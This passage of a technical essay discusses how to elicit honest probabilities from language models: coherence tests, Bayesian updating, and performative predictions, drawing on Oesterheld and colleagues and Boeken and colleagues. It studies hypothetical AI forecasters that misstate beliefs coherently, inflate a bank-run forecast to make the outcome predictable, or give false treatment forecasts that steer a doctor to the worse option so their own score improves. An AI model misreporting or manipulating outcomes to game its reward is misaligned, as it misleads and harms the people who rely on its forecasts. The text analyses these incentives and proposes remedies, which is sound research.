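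Coherence also depends on the elicitation protocol. GPT-OSS-120B became less coherent when the prompt named the company, and much less so when it included a news headline. Irrelevant remarks such as "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way" also reduced coherence, and the worst of them increased the guaranteed profit about tenfold. Sampling noise explains little of this, because 95% of the model's answers were identical in all five repetitions. Asking all 14 questions in one prompt almost eliminated the contradictions.

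Filbry and colleagues found the same contrast with questions about future events. When the questions were asked in separate conversations, three models broke basic rules of probability in more than half of the test cases for almost every rule. When they were asked in one conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one case in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. But a model that can read its earlier answers can make the next number fit them, so coherence within a conversation is weaker evidence that the model already had consistent beliefs than coherence across separate conversations.

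A related test checks whether a model updates its probabilities consistently when it receives evidence. Suppose a model gives an answer a 50% chance of being right and says that a certain document is four times as likely to exist if the answer is right than if it is wrong. By Bayes' rule, the probability after seeing the document should be 80%. If the model says 60%, its statements contradict each other, whether or not the answer is right. *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (Chen, Jörke and colleagues, 2026) ran a test of this kind and reached the conclusion in its title. According to Filbry and colleagues, it compared models' updated probabilities for four hypotheses with those implied by the models' own starting probabilities and likelihoods. *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' probabilities were often better before they received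 extra information than after.

Reasoning makes a large difference to how consistently models update their beliefs. Filbry and colleagues had models play Twenty Questions and checked whether each update followed Bayes' rule, given the model's own estimates of how well each animal fitted the answers. All five models soon drifted far from the rule without reasoning, but Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent with it for up to ten questions when it could reason.

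### Coherent and false

Suppose a model's beliefs about which city hosted the 1904 Olympics are 70% for St. Louis, 20% for Chicago and 10% for Paris, but it reports 10%, 20% and 70%, which also add up to 100%. If it also reports 30% for "St. Louis or Chicago" and 90% for "not St. Louis", no set of bets at those odds would guarantee it a loss, even though it has misstated its beliefs about St. Louis and Paris. Andrews and Sarkar note that a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is also coherent. A training reward for coherence alone would reward these forecasters as much as an honest one.

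Incoherence doesn't prove dishonesty either. Yamin and colleagues point out that a decision maker can honestly hold beliefs that don't obey the laws of probability.

The test can still detect shading that depends on how someone asks the question. If a fee leads an agent to report a 90% chance of success when it believes 70%, but in another conversation it reports a 30% chance of failure, the total of 120% reveals the inconsistency without anyone observing the outcome. The test would miss an agent that exaggerates consistently, because that agent would report a 10% chance of failure and the total would be 100%.

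### Forecasts that change the outcome

Scoring rules also assume that the report doesn't affect the event. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studies what happens when it does. In its example, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, in which many customers withdraw their money at once. Readers see the forecast and decide whether to withdraw their own money.

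Let f(q) be the chance of a run after a forecast of q, and suppose that f(q) = 0.3 + 0.5q. An honest forecast must equal the chance that results from it, which mathematicians call a fixed point. Here the only one is 60%, since 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6. Under the quadratic rule, the average payment for a forecast of q works out to

0.7 + 0.1q

The honest forecast earns 76 cents on average, but a forecast of 100% earns 80 cents. Forecasting 100% raises the chance of a run to 80%, which makes the outcome easier to predict, and this gain outweighs the penalty for overstating the chance.

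In Oesterheld and colleagues' own version, the honest forecasts are 10%, 60% and 90%. Under the quadratic rule they earn 91, 76 and 91 cents, so the expert prefers a nearly certain run to an uncertain one. The most profitable forecast is again 100%, which makes the chance of a run about 95%.

The general result follows from the earlier construction of scoring rules from a convex function G. The expected payment is now G(q) + (f(q) − q)G′(q). Setting its slope to zero shows that the best forecast between 0 and 1 satisfies

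q − f(q) = f′(q) × G′(q)/G″(q)

The left side is the error in the forecast, and f′(q) is the forecast's influence on the event. For the quadratic rule, the last ratio is q − ½. If each extra point in the forecast adds 0.2 points to the chance of a run, and the forecast that scores best is 80%, it is too high by 0.2 × 0.3, or 6 percentage points. The error is zero only if the forecast has no influence at that point or G is flat there, which under the quadratic rule happens only at 50%.

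Oesterheld and colleagues prove that this problem affects every strictly proper scoring rule. For any forecast strictly between 0 and 1, there is some way forecasts could influence the outcome that would make it the only honest forecast but let another forecast score higher. If that influence is smooth and drawn at random, then under mild conditions an honest forecast in that range almost never scores highest.

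### Can a different rule or training method help?

With two possible outcomes, a scoring rule can make the error as small as the designer likes, provided the forecast's influence is limited. The rule must keep G′(q)/G″(q) small everywhere. For example, G′(q) = e^(Kq) gives a ratio of 1/K, so with K = 20 and an influence of 0.5, the forecast with the best expected score is off by at most 2.5 percentage points. But a small misreport then lowers the expected score nearly 800 times as much at a probability of two thirds as at one third, so a model trained with this rule might hardly learn to forecast in the lower range. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with such a guarantee has this kind of imbalance. The exponential rule also gives some honest forecasts better expected scores than others, such as 90% over 10% in the bank example.

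With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. In simulations that used the quadratic rule with five outcomes and 948 random patterns of influence, the average distance between the highest-scoring forecast and the true probabilities was 0.10.

The more promising remedy is to change how the forecaster learns. The forecaster can treat the chance of a run as fixed while choosing a forecast, then update that chance and choose again. In the simple bank example, starting from 100%, the forecasts would be 80%, 70%, 65% and 62.5%, approaching the honest 60%. Oesterheld and colleagues show that repeated training of this kind leads to honest forecasts under suitable conditions. When several forecasts would be honest, the one the model reaches depends on where it starts, not on which would score best. Reinforcement learning that rewards a forecast based on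 the outcome it helped to cause would restore the original incentive.

Another option is to forecast the result of each possible response, such as the chance of a run if the central bank lends money and if it doesn't. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, show that this can ensure that a correct forecast exists, but does not by itself ensure that reporting it earns the best score. Suppose one treatment works for 50% of patients and another for 25%, and a doctor picks whichever has the higher forecast. An honest forecaster has an expected squared error of 0.25. If the forecaster instead reports 20% for the better treatment and 25% for the other, the doctor picks the worse one and the expected error falls to 0.19. The false forecast is never tested, because no patient receives the better treatment.

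Boeken and colleagues suggest two solutions. The forecaster can receive a share of the benefit to the patient, plus a bonus from a proper scoring rule that is too small to affect the choice of treatment. Alternatively, the scorer can estimate how much of the error was unavoidable and subtract it, so that the forecaster no longer improves its score by steering the doctor toward a predictable result. With the Brier score, this second method requires at least two patients for each treatment the doctor uses. It rewards accuracy only for those treatments, so it does not penalize a false forecast about an untried one.
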